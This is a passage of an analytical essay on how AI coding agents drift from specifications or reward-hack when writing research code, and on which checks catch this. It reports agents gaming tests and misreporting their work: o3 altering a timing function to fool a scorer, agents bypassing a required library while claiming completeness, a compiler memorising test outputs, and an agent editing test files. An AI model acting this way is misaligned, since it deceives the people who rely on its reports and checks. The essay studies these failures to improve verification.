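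Research code can create the same kind of conflict by accident. If a researcher asks an agent to reproduce a published score that the method as described can't reach, the agent has to choose between following the method and matching the score. *ImpossibleBench* suggests that the agent should have a clear way to report the conflict.

### How cheating affects measurements of ability

Agents have also cheated on tasks that involve research code. In METR's RE-Bench, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that reports the time in order to trick the scoring program.

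Cheating like this makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate by giving the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure lowers the estimate, perhaps too far, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. A single time horizon for this model therefore means little without an explanation of how METR treated cheating.

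### The hard case: Building to the Test

An agent can also pass a sound set of tests while leaving out what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They asked agents to take an interactive data table written for the web interface framework React and rebuild it for another framework, Angular. The result had to be a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own pages.

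The agents ran in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 tests that clicked column headings, selected rows and so on to compare the new table with the original. These tests needed a web page that displayed the table, so they ran on a demo page rather than directly on the library.

The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed, and their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped this warning and some other guidance. Two models each did three runs per condition, for a total of 18 runs.

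#### What the agents delivered

The researchers then inspected how the code handled four functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. If the demo page used the library for a function, there was no problem. If the library contained the function but the demo page used its own copy, they called the library "dead" for that function. In the remaining cases, the library had no working version of the function.

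| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a dead or missing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Without a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without a warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

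Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, every run except one scored at least 221, but part of the library was dead code or missing in five of the six GPT-5.5 runs and two of the six Claude runs.

The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, in which the agent never ran the tests. It built a real library and stopped after about nine minutes. This suggests that using the tests matters more than having access to them, although it is only one run.

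To confirm that a function was dead, the researchers disabled the library's version and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the demo page wasn't using the library. In a Claude run whose demo page did use the library, the number of passing tests fell from 29 to 17. For all 12 functions that the researchers had classed as dead, the number of passing tests stayed the same without the library's code.

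In the most extreme result, GPT-5.5 wrote a program in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and it passed 221 tests. The agent wrote in its final message that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing".

#### How much the results show

A dead function may still work. The experiment shows that the demo page didn't use the library's code, but the researchers didn't test whether that code would work in another page. They could have, because they built their own demo pages to test the libraries from the first condition. In four of the seven affected runs, every problem was a dead function, so the user may still have received a usable library with some duplicate code. In the other three runs, functions were missing.

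The zeros in the first two rows also need careful interpretation. The agents in those runs didn't provide a demo page that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote pages that called the library, and the agents had no chance to bypass it there. One of the Claude libraries in this group lacked a component for moving around with the arrow keys, but the audit doesn't count it as missing.

The remaining problem is still serious. Three runs with nearly perfect scores left out parts of the library that the user had requested, and the test results did not show that anything was missing.

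### Is building to the test reward hacking?

Ma and colleagues say this isn't reward hacking, which they associate with a faulty measure that an agent can exploit because it rewards the wrong thing or reveals the answers. Their tests were sound, because a correct library would pass all of them. The agents couldn't read the test code, and the instructions didn't make a high score the goal.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't follow from the two-part definition. A check can be accurate in everything it measures and still leave out part of the task. The 222 tests measure how the table behaves on a page, but not whether that behaviour comes from a reusable library. An agent that puts all the code in the demo page therefore passes. SpecBench's visible tests are also accurate, since a correct compiler passes them all, but the table of memorised outputs is still an obvious case of reward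 hacking.

The agents also had a task description stating that the automated checks covered only some of the required behaviour. It called for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out a single large demo.

*Building to the Test* itself comes close to accepting the label in its discussion. It considers whether the agents' behaviour is a failure of integrity, in which the agent games a measure it knows is only a substitute, or a failure of competence, in which the agent doesn't realise that the demo page should use the library.

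There is some evidence for each. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the testing program. This sounds like a deliberate choice, although the agent may have thought that the tests covered everything that mattered. In their final messages, the agents described complete libraries. They may not have noticed what was missing, or they may have misreported it. The researchers had only the published summaries of the agents' reasoning, so they couldn't settle the question.

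Agents' final messages can also misreport what they did. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues compared agents' closing reports with records of their actions. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones. No report that admitted a partial failure was wrong. An admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, which is relevant to the notes in the Hanabi files.

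The three runs with missing functions count as reward hacking if the definition doesn't require intent. The runs with only dead functions are less clear, because the requested library exists and may work. If the definition does require intent, the evidence is too weak to classify any of the seven runs as reward hacking.

These findings concern a software library, not research code. In research, the closest equivalent would be an experiment whose code includes the new method but produces its results without using it. *AgentSWE* found something similar when agents added features to existing programs. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, some of the new features were missing, unused or only partly implemented. But this was also software with a detailed specification. *Building to the Test* covers one task and 18 runs, so we can't infer from it how often agents would do this in an experiment.

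### Drift, bugs and reward hacking compared

The failures in the Trehan and Chopra study look quite different when set beside these cases. Four questions help to separate them.

| Case | Did the code depart from the specification? | Did this help the agent pass a check? | Did the agent disclose it? | Did the agent know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype disclaimers in the Hanabi files | Yes, the agent wrote a prototype instead of the full experiment | Only if delivering a file counts as the check | Yes, in the files | Yes, judging by its notes |
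| Actor-critic switch in WM-1 | Yes, the agent removed the tree search | It avoided the time limit, but no test or score depended on it | Partly, because it announced the switch but kept the old name | It knew about the switch, but claimed to have kept the core idea |
| Dummy rewards in WM-2 | Yes, probably by accident | No, the evaluation scores were meaningless | No known disclosure | Unclear |
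| Dead or missing library | Yes where functions were missing, less clearly where they were dead | Yes, with scores of 221 or 222 out of 222 | Not in the final messages that the researchers quote | Unclear |
| Memorised test inputs | Yes, there was no real compiler | Yes, it passed 97% of the visible tests | Not reported | Almost certainly |

The dummy rewards made WM-2 look worse, so they were a bug rather than reward hacking. In WM-1, the switch removed a timeout, which limits how long a program can run but doesn't test whether it works as intended. A broad definition of reward hacking could include the switch, but implementation drift describes it better.

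The last question, whether the agent acted deliberately, is the hardest to answer. There is little doubt about the memorising compiler, because an agent can't store the expected outputs of a set of test programs by accident. In the dead library case, the same code could come from a deliberate shortcut or a misunderstanding.

#### The one-file attempt

Trehan and Chopra described the Hanabi files as reward hacking or drift. On a strict definition, they are disclosed drift rather than reward hacking, because the model labelled them as prototypes and the shortcut had no known test to pass or agreed score to raise. Even "drift" assumes the model simplified the code because it ran into difficulty, but it may have planned a prototype from the start.

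The files count as reward hacking only under a loose definition that treats the request for one complete Python file as the check. A short program that runs and has the right section headings could then appear to meet the request. But the agent's notes, which explain that the program isn't the full experiment, are evidence against this reading. An agent trying to pass off a prototype as finished work would have a reason to leave them out.

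The classification matters because the two problems need different remedies. The Hanabi files already contained the information the researchers needed. Someone had to read the notes and then send the program back for the missing parts, divide the work into smaller pieces or agree to a smaller experiment. Hidden tests would have confirmed that the program was incomplete, but wouldn't have shown how to complete it.

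The problem with the memorising compiler was the check. AIDE selected programs by visible score, so a clearer request for a compiler wouldn't have changed which one it selected. To change that, the developers would have had to add tests the agent couldn't memorise to the score, or reject programs that stored the answers.

If researchers treat drift as reward hacking and add visible tests, they may make things worse by giving the agent a new target to build to. If they treat reward hacking as drift and only restate the specification, the agent may continue as before. GPT-5.5, for example, was clearly asked for a reusable library and warned not to treat the tests as the goal. In both runs where it used the tests under that warning, it bypassed most of the library.

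## Checking whether the code implements the method

Drift and reward hacking often don't show in the output of research code. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) describes "runnable but unfaithful code", which passes quick tests and may produce plausible results. For example, the code might use a generic training loop instead of the target paper's algorithm, or change one term of a loss.

Human researchers publish code like this too. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, give the example of a paper whose network adjusts a layer's output f with two learned values, σ and μ:

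new output = σf + μ

The published code first passes both values through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network can therefore never amplify a signal or shift it downward, although the method in the paper allows both. The code runs without error, so someone who only ran it would have no reason to suspect a mismatch.

Researchers can check code in several ways, but each of them misses some kinds of failure.

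| Check | Outdated libraries | Implementation drift | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Finds calls that no longer exist | No | No |
| Unit tests the agent can see | Find changed behaviour in the parts they cover | Only if a test can tell the two methods apart | No, because the agent can fit its code to them |
| Held-out tests | Same as visible tests | Same as visible tests | Often, but honest mistakes also fail them |
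| Comparison with a published baseline | Sometimes, if the score changes | In the baseline, but not in the new method | Rarely |
| Disabling a component | No | Only if the program doesn't use the component | Only if the program doesn't use the component |
| A rubric scored by a model | Only if the rubric lists versions | Yes, if the model reads the code correctly | Sometimes, for example when the code stores answers |
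| Reading raw logs | Yes, if they record installations | Often, if they record the agent's changes | Sometimes, for example when the agent edits a test |

### Running the code and comparing results

A program that finishes without errors has working imports and valid function calls. It may still use a library function whose behaviour has changed, or implement a different method from the one intended.

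For this reason, *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures separately whether an agent's code runs and whether it gives the right result. It contains 12 extensions of published AI papers, and a specialist implemented each one. The agent receives the paper, its code and a description of the extension, but not the specialist's solution.

One task was to retrain a model without early stopping, a common technique that ends training when the model stops improving on held-out validation data. An agent that left it on would write a program that runs and prints a believable score, but for the wrong experiment.

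To find the right result, Edwards and colleagues ran the specialist's solution five times with different random seeds. If m is the average result and s the standard deviation, the agent's result had to fall in this range:

m − 2s to m + 2s

When a task had no random variation, the result had to match exactly. Edwards and colleagues report that checking results against the range produced no false positives or false negatives. The best agent, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded in about 33% of its attempts. With human-written hints, the best success rate was still below 44%.

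These success rates are from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The method of checking is still useful. Its main limitation is that it requires an existing correct implementation of the extension, which a researcher testing a new idea doesn't have.

The researcher usually has a published baseline. If the code for the baseline reproduces its known score, the data, training and evaluation are probably sound. This comparison exposed the broken baseline in WM-2. However, it doesn't test code that only the new method uses, so an agent could reproduce the baseline and still replace the new method with something simpler.

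The comparison can also take a lot of computing time. Edwards and colleagues chose extensions that would run in under 12 hours on one A100, a high-end graphics processor, but running one with five seeds could take up to 60 hours.

Another option is to disable the new component and see whether the result changes, as *Building to the Test* did with library code. In an experiment, an unchanged score can mean that the program isn't using the component, or that the component works as intended but doesn't help, which is a legitimate finding.

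Fixing the random seed helps to distinguish a component that is useless from one that the program never uses. A component that takes part in training will almost always change the numbers a little, even if it is useless. If the results with and without the component are identical to the last digit, the program is probably not using it. This test only works if repeated runs of the same program give identical results, which they don't always do on GPUs.

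Disabling a component also can't show whether it is the one the plan specified. In WM-1, the plan called for a tree search, but the code used an actor-critic method. Removing that method would have changed the results without revealing the mismatch.

### Tests and who writes them

A unit test runs a small part of a program on an input and checks the output. Unit tests are good at finding specific mistakes, but code that passes them may still be unfinished.

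METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. The four submissions that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average.

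Most of the objections to those four submissions concerned missing tests, documentation or formatting, which matter less in a research prototype. Only one of the four got the core functionality wrong. That figure is more relevant to research code, but a sample of four is too small to estimate a rate, and the model is now old. *Building to the Test* showed that newer models can still pass tests with incomplete work.

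Research code often comes with few tests, so a researcher may ask the agent to write them. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. For each task, the agent received one written requirement, the project's code and a working reference implementation. It had to write checks that would reject any program that broke the requirement and accept any that met it.

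If the requirement is to sort products by price, a good check accepts any order for two products with the same price, because the requirement doesn't specify how to order ties. A check that requires alphabetical order for ties, just because the reference implementation happens to use it, will reject correct programs.

The researchers tried each set of checks on the reference implementation, on a version that broke the requirement, and on correct alternative implementations. They picked broken versions that the project's own tests failed to catch. They counted a set of checks as faithful only if it judged every version correctly.

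| Agent | Rejected the broken version | Rejected a correct version | Faithful | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |

GPT-5.6 Sol detected more violations than GLM-5.3 but also rejected more correct programs, and the two ended up about equally faithful. A benchmark that counted only detected violations would put GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead.

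The agents also tended to write checks that matched whatever implementation they saw. On a subset of 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the broken version as the reference and again told them to follow the written requirement. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and 12% to 41% of the checks rejected the original, correct program.

Drift creates much the same situation, because an agent that tests its own simplified method can see the simplified code while writing the tests. A researcher could instead have the checks written from the paper before any code exists. This seems sensible, but *SpecGuardBench* doesn't test it, because its agents always had an implementation to look at. Its projects are also ordinary software, and checks for a new training method may be harder to write.

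The papers in the SLUMP benchmark have about 19 components each, so at these prices, having an agent write checks for all of one paper's components would cost roughly $8 to $34. The larger burden would be the time a person spends reviewing the checks, since about 40% to 55% of them could be wrong.

#### What held-out tests miss

Withholding tests stops an agent from fitting its code to them directly. But a gap between visible and held-out test results doesn't always mean reward hacking, because ordinary unfinished programs in SpecBench also had one. Some reward hacks also produce no gap.

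In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to find reward hacking: held-out tests, a language model that judged the finished solution, and an automatic check for changes to the test files. They gave agents 154 difficult programming contest problems and let them read and edit the visible tests, but withheld up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents.

Nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, the team ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting the published percentages into counts gives the following results for all three agents together:

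| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed some visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut that works for some inputs | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |

Reward hacks should appear in the middle column, but only two of the five did. That column also contains four honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. The reward hack that passed every test came from Gemini CLI, which had changed a test file. The check for edited files can catch this, but it also flagged five runs in which Gemini CLI deleted the test files after its solution had passed, probably to tidy up.

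Gabor and colleagues found that the model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that the held-out tests added little. However, people mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had already flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a reward hack that all the methods missed would probably not appear in the counts.

The judge's task was also fairly easy, because a contest solution is a single short file and the problem statement specifies exactly what it should do. A judge checking research code has to compare a whole paper with many files.

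### Reading the code against the paper

Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested models on this harder comparison. They used GitHub issues and reproducibility studies to collect 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code, and used GPT-5 to create another 543 by changing code. They gave 22 models the papers and code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%).

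When the models did report a mismatch, they were usually right. The researchers checked additional reports on 20 papers by hand and confirmed 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5. So a reported mismatch is worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the code is correct.

The models were best at finding steps that the paper describes but the code leaves out. They were worse at finding places where the code does something different from the paper, and worst at finding important things in the code that the paper doesn't mention.

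This is fairly encouraging for drift, because an agent that drops a component creates the easiest type to find.

The models found fewer mismatches when the paper and code were longer, and most did worst on the most recent papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training. Even without the paper, they found about half as many mismatches as they did with it, partly because they could remember some papers. Memory wouldn't help them in this way with an unpublished idea.

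The 46.7% also can't be used as an estimate for code written by agents. People wrote the papers and nearly all of the code in the real cases, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych deliberately left out ordinary bugs. An agent's drift could be easier to spot than a human researcher's undocumented change, or it could be harder to spot if it comes with a misleading explanation.

#### Searching in both directions

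A model that starts from the paper and looks for each step in the code can easily miss steps that appear only in the code. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore has some agents start from the paper and others from the code.

With GPT-5.4, a single agent found 58.7% of the mismatches, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. A simple team of agents searching from paper to code and from code to paper found 75.0%, but only 74.2% of its reports were correct. The team raised more false alarms for two reasons. An agent might read a specific implementation into a vague sentence and then object to an equally valid alternative in the code. Agents that started from the code also reported minor details, such as setup steps, that no paper needs to mention.

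*Dude* addresses this by having the paper and code agents discuss each doubtful claim and by filtering out details that don't matter to the paper's contribution. Liu and colleagues report that it found a larger share of mismatches than the other methods they tested, by up to 22.8 percentage points.

Starting from the code helps reveal undocumented additions, which can produce a gain that readers then credit to the new method. For example, if an agent adds a better training schedule to the new method but not to the baseline, the comparison is unfair even though the code includes every step in the paper.

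#### Using a list of components

A rubric lists the components in advance, so the model only has to judge whether each one is present and correct. In the SLUMP benchmark, a model using such a rubric usually agreed with human raters. That agreement isn't directly comparable with the 46.7%, because scoring a listed component is a different task from finding an unknown mismatch. But the models in *IdeaAMBIG* also did much better once they were shown the problem.

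The quality of the grading depends on the rubric. If the rubric only requires that the code "uses a perceptual loss", code that calculates the loss without training on it may get full marks. Good rubrics also take a lot of work when experts have to write one for each paper, as they did for PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 machine learning papers.

*ReproAgent* has a model write the list instead. The model extracts each requirement from the paper, assigns it to a file and records which lines are supposed to implement it. Another step labels each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong part of the code or inconsistent with the paper, and sends failures back for repair. The system also runs the program. This finds broken code but not working code that departs from the paper.

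With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7 out of 100 on the version of PaperBench that grades only the code, compared with 73.5 for DeepCode, which doesn't maintain such a list. Hu and colleagues removed the list in a separate test and report that the results support its use, but they ran each version only once per paper. Another weakness of a model-written list is that any requirement the model overlooks will be missing from both the plan and the check.

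### Reports and raw logs

In the Trehan and Chopra study, the models that evaluated experiments often relied on report files that the coding agent had written during the experiment instead of looking at the raw logs. Even when the results showed clear failures, they repeated the positive headline figures and ignored the rest.

Trehan and Chopra recommend using a program to check the raw logs, statistics and original data, or at least instructing a model evaluator to focus on them. This is good advice, but they didn't test how much difference the raw material makes to the same evaluator. They also suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too optimistic. If so, an evaluator could misread a raw log too. Ding and colleagues mention that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, had earlier found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated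 its own work.

Nor did the evaluators always miss failures. The same module reported the missing tree search in WM-1 and the broken baseline in WM-2.

A raw log is what the program and tools output, such as error messages, training scores and the versions of installed packages. Trehan and Chopra also had Claude Code write a log of its decisions at the end of each session. This second log can help someone follow the project, but it is the agent's own account, so it needs the same checking as a report.

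Logs of an agent's actions can reveal problems that no test of the final code would. When METR checked the runs in its 2025 comparison, it discovered that the agent had sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, and it excluded those runs. In a research project, if an agent rewrote the training method after a timeout, the same kind of log would show it.

### Which checks would have caught the severed gradient?

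In WM-2, a .detach() call stopped the new loss from training the decoder. A much smaller example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose a decoder has one parameter, θ, and outputs 2θ. The correct output is 6, and the loss is the squared difference:

L = (2θ − 6)²

Training starts at θ = 1 and changes θ by 0.1 times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss.

| | Correct code | Code with .detach() |
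|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 16 | 16 |
| Gradient of the loss | −16 | 0 |
| θ after one step | 2.6 | 1 |
| Loss after one step | 0.64 | 16 |

Both versions calculate the same loss at the start, so a test of that number passes either way. The difference appears only when the program trains on that loss. In a program this small, PyTorch would stop with an error because nothing would be left to train. In WM-2, other losses were still training other parts of the model, so the program could continue.

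Trehan and Chopra don't report what their checks cost, so the costs below are rough estimates.

| Check | Would it have caught the fault? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | No | None |
| Testing the value of the loss | No, the value is correct | Seconds |
| Testing whether the decoder changes after one training step | Yes | Seconds |
| Held-out tests | Only if one of them tests the decoder's training | Seconds to run, but someone has to write them |
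| Comparing the baseline with published results | No, the ordinary Dreamer baseline doesn't use the new loss | At least one full training run |
| Disabling the new loss, with a fixed seed | Yes, the results should be identical | Two runs of a few steps |
| Having a model score a rubric | Probably, if the rubric asks whether the loss trains the decoder | A few model calls and the time to write the rubric |
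| Reading raw logs | Possibly, if the new loss barely falls or the program records gradients | A few minutes |

The easiest reliable check is to run one training step and list which parts of the model changed. In WM-2, the step should change the decoder but not CLIP, which the plan kept frozen. A researcher can run this check without already suspecting a .detach() call, and it works for most neural networks.

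It wouldn't have found the zero rewards, however, because a critic can still change while it learns to predict zero. Printing the smallest and largest reward would have revealed that problem just as quickly. Neither test would have helped in WM-1, where the actor and critic could train normally and the only way to notice the missing tree search was to compare the code with the plan.

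## The argument for working in iterations

An agent that works in steps could compare its code with the plan after every change. Trehan and Chopra concluded from the Hanabi attempt that research code has to be developed in steps, through "a more iterative process than training models for Kaggle challenges". They think unmodified AIDE won't be enough.

AIDE already runs, repairs and improves its scripts many times, so the comparison is odd if taken literally. But AIDE reacts only to crashes and scores, and never checks a script against a plan. For research code, what the agent checks in each round matters more than the number of rounds.

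Trehan and Chopra give this conclusion in a single sentence and don't set out the reasoning. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification before the work starts.
2. Some errors show up only when the code runs.
3. The agent can find an error's true cause.
4. Each round brings the code closer to the specification, and not merely closer to running.

Incomplete specifications and hidden errors would explain why one attempt isn't enough. But further attempts help only if the agent diagnoses its errors correctly and keeps to the specification while it fixes them.

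### Nobody can write a complete specification in advance

Published papers leave out many implementation details. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* describes papers that don't give their random seeds or the data points they sampled for training. One paper gives the equations for an example but not the amount of noise to add. A new idea usually comes with even less detail, since nobody has implemented it yet.

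*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou et al., 2026) measures how much agents gain when someone fills in such details along the way. Its 102 tasks come from published papers and their code. In each task, the agent gets the paper, the surrounding code and a description of a function or class to write, and has up to ten rounds to get it right. Unit tests run the agent's code and the original code with the same random seed and compare the outputs. After a failed round, the agent receives feedback at one of five levels, each adding to the one before.

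| Level | What the feedback adds | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The log from running the code | 29.4% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 1 | A short description of the failure | 45.1% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| 2 | An explanation of why it happened | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| 3 | Instructions, in words, for correcting it | 63.7% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | The correct code | 71.6% | 70.6% | 48.0% |

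The percentages are the share of tasks solved within ten rounds. The agent had ten rounds at every level, so GPT-5's rise from 29.4% to 71.6% doesn't measure the benefit of iterating. Part of the rise also comes from giving the agent the correct code, without which the best result is 63.7%. More rounds do help, since Miao and colleagues report that every model passed many more tests after ten rounds than after one.

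Missing information also seems to have been a large part of the problem. About half of GPT-5's errors came from missing knowledge or context, such as a convention that the task description didn't mention. A third came from misreading the paper or the instructions, and only 11% were syntax or runtime errors. GPT-5 classified the errors itself, but human annotators agreed with it on 98% of a sample of 100.

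However, the "human" feedback in *RECODE-H* came from a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which could see the original code. A complete specification existed from the start, and the feedback revealed it a little at a time. The benchmark shows that agents do badly when details are missing, but not that those details couldn't have been given at the start.

Some of the gaps in the Lossfunk projects were also avoidable. A researcher consulted on WM-1 had warned that it would need a lot of compute, and Dreamer was already known to need to collect new experience as it learns. Trehan and Chopra recommend writing more down in advance. They argue that human researchers make many small decisions as they work, and that an autonomous agent needs these decisions in its plan.

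When a plan leaves out a detail, running the code may not reveal it. If the plan doesn't give the size of the baseline, for example, the program will run with a small one or a large one, and neither run shows which the researcher wanted, so the agent has to ask.

### Some errors show up only when the code runs

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark made by removing 85 functions from the code of four machine learning papers. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing function, run the experiment and report results within 5% of the originals.

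The first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, so an agent limited to one attempt would usually have delivered broken code. In 29.1% of runs, the agent got the program working again after a crash.

Kim and colleagues also compared agents that could choose their own next step with a fixed procedure, in which the model looked up relevant text and code, wrote the missing function and ran the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks with the fixed procedure and 35.3% when it could choose its next step. No whole number of tasks out of 85 gives 8.3%, so the two figures may not cover the same tasks, and the exact gain is uncertain.

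The best objection is that models that reason at length before answering may gain less from iterating. In the same experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini, one such model, passed 27.8% with the fixed procedure and 33.3% when it could choose its steps. It gained much less from debugging because it did so much better without it. These are old models, and newer ones may get more right in the first draft. But reasoning can't fully replace running the code, because an agent can only estimate beforehand how long training will take or whether it will be stable.

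Agents that could run and debug their code still failed most of the harder tasks. When the researchers removed two functions at once, the best pass rate fell from 36.5% to 9.6%, and with five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing.

#### Starting again is different from iterating

Kim and colleagues also gave agents five separate attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt passed. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8% to 42.2%.

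That is a smaller gain than it may seem. If GPT-4o had the same 35.3% chance on every task and every attempt, five attempts would solve

1 − (1 − 0.353)⁵ ≈ 89%

of them. It actually solved 48.2%, so about half the tasks defeated it five times in a row. More attempts help mainly with tasks that an agent can already do some of the time.

The researchers also used the true results to pick the successful attempt, and the gain was smaller when the model had to pick. Someone testing a new idea doesn't have the true results, and relying on visible tests instead can favour a program that merely exploits them, as happened with the compiler that memorised its tests.

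### The agent can find an error's true cause

In 18.6% of the AutoExperiment runs, the agent recovered from a crash and ended up with correct code. Many crashes are easy to diagnose because the error message shows which line failed and why.

But the Hanabi agent blamed a correct import for an unrelated error and changed it back, and in WM-1 Claude Code replaced the method because the program was slow. More rounds would have given both agents more chances to make these mistakes.

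The results in *RECODE-H* suggest that agents often struggle to diagnose their failures. Even at the lowest feedback level, agents had the log from running their code. Adding a description of the failure and an explanation of its cause raised GPT-5's score from 29.4% to 55.9%. The explanation would have helped much less if GPT-5 could have worked out the cause from the log. But something else probably contributed to the gain, because o4-mini could see the correct code when it wrote the explanations and may have included details of the method.

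A correct diagnosis helps only if the agent acts on it. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether agents acted on the feedback, and found that agents almost never fixed an error without acting on the feedback about it. As an agent, GPT-5 acted on 80.2% of the feedback at level 1 and 90.1% at level 4, while Claude Sonnet 4 acted on less of the feedback as it became more explicit. Agents were also less likely to act on feedback about misreading the method than on feedback about syntax, which is a problem for research code because it has to implement the method correctly.

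Iterative debugging also depends on a visible error. The `.detach()` call in WM-2 produced no error message, so another round of debugging had nothing to start from.

### Each round brings the code closer to the specification

This is the weakest of the four premises. Claude Code was already working iteratively in both world-model projects, and both still drifted. In WM-1, iteration led to the drift, because the agent removed the tree search in response to a failed run. In WM-2, the agent fixed an error that stopped the code from running, the size of the decoder's images, after several attempts, but the zero rewards and the blocked loss stayed in the program.

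AutoExperiment points the same way. Agents got the code working again in 29.1% of runs but got it right in only 18.6%. If those correct runs are all among the repaired ones, as Kim and colleagues seem to mean, then 36% of the repaired programs ran and gave the wrong result:

(29.1 − 18.6) / 29.1 ≈ 0.36

Even a correct result doesn't prove that the agent followed the paper. When one function was missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it. Agents often followed the surrounding code more than the paper's description. Access to the paper mattered only when more functions were missing.

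More iterations can make drift more likely. Suppose every repair has a 5% chance of removing part of the method without causing an error. After 20 repairs, the chance that something is missing is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate. But the risk grows with each round that can remove something without a check detecting it.

Results on PaperBench also give little reason to think that iteration is enough. Hu and colleagues collected scores for its basic scaffold and its iterative one, IterAgent, on the version of the benchmark that grades only the code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterAgent averaged 16.2 out of 100 and the basic scaffold 19.8. With Gemini 3 Flash, IterAgent was slightly ahead, at 20.6 against 19.3.

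*RECODE-H* is again the best evidence for the premise, because its agents got closer to the original method as they worked. Its tests compare each attempt with the original code, so an agent can't pass by writing working code for a different method. The premise seems to hold when every round includes a check against the specification. A researcher with a new method has no original code to compare against, so they have to find another way to provide that check.

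### Revising the code and revealing the specification

"Iterative" can also mean that the agent learns what to build one request at a time. The SLUMP benchmark tested this, and both of its agents built less faithful programs when the specification arrived gradually. This is a reason to give the agent everything already known at the start, and then let it work in steps. It isn't evidence against iterating on code, because the agents could run and revise their code either way.

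The feedback in *RECODE-H* both reports errors and reveals more of the method. *RECODE-H*'s gains don't conflict with SLUMP's losses, because revealing a missing detail late is better than never revealing it, but probably worse than including it from the beginning.

Researchers also change the specification when results surprise them. In AS-1, for example, the revision module changed the question and wrote new hypotheses to match. This is a normal part of research, and anyone could read the new question. In WM-1, by contrast, Claude Code changed the method to suit the program it could get running but left the original hypothesis unchanged.

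### Designs that tie iterations to the specification

Several groups have tried to build the missing check into the agent's work. Nearly all the results below come from the people who built the system being tested.

#### Writing code and running it as separate tasks

Trehan and Chopra responded to drift by splitting up the coding work. The agent first wrote the code files, then checked and tested them for errors before running the experiment. This lets a person or another model compare the code with the plan before the experiment uses expensive computing time. They mention a similar approach by a team at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, whose agents work in Jupyter notebooks. These divide a program into cells that run one at a time, so an error stays within a small piece of code.

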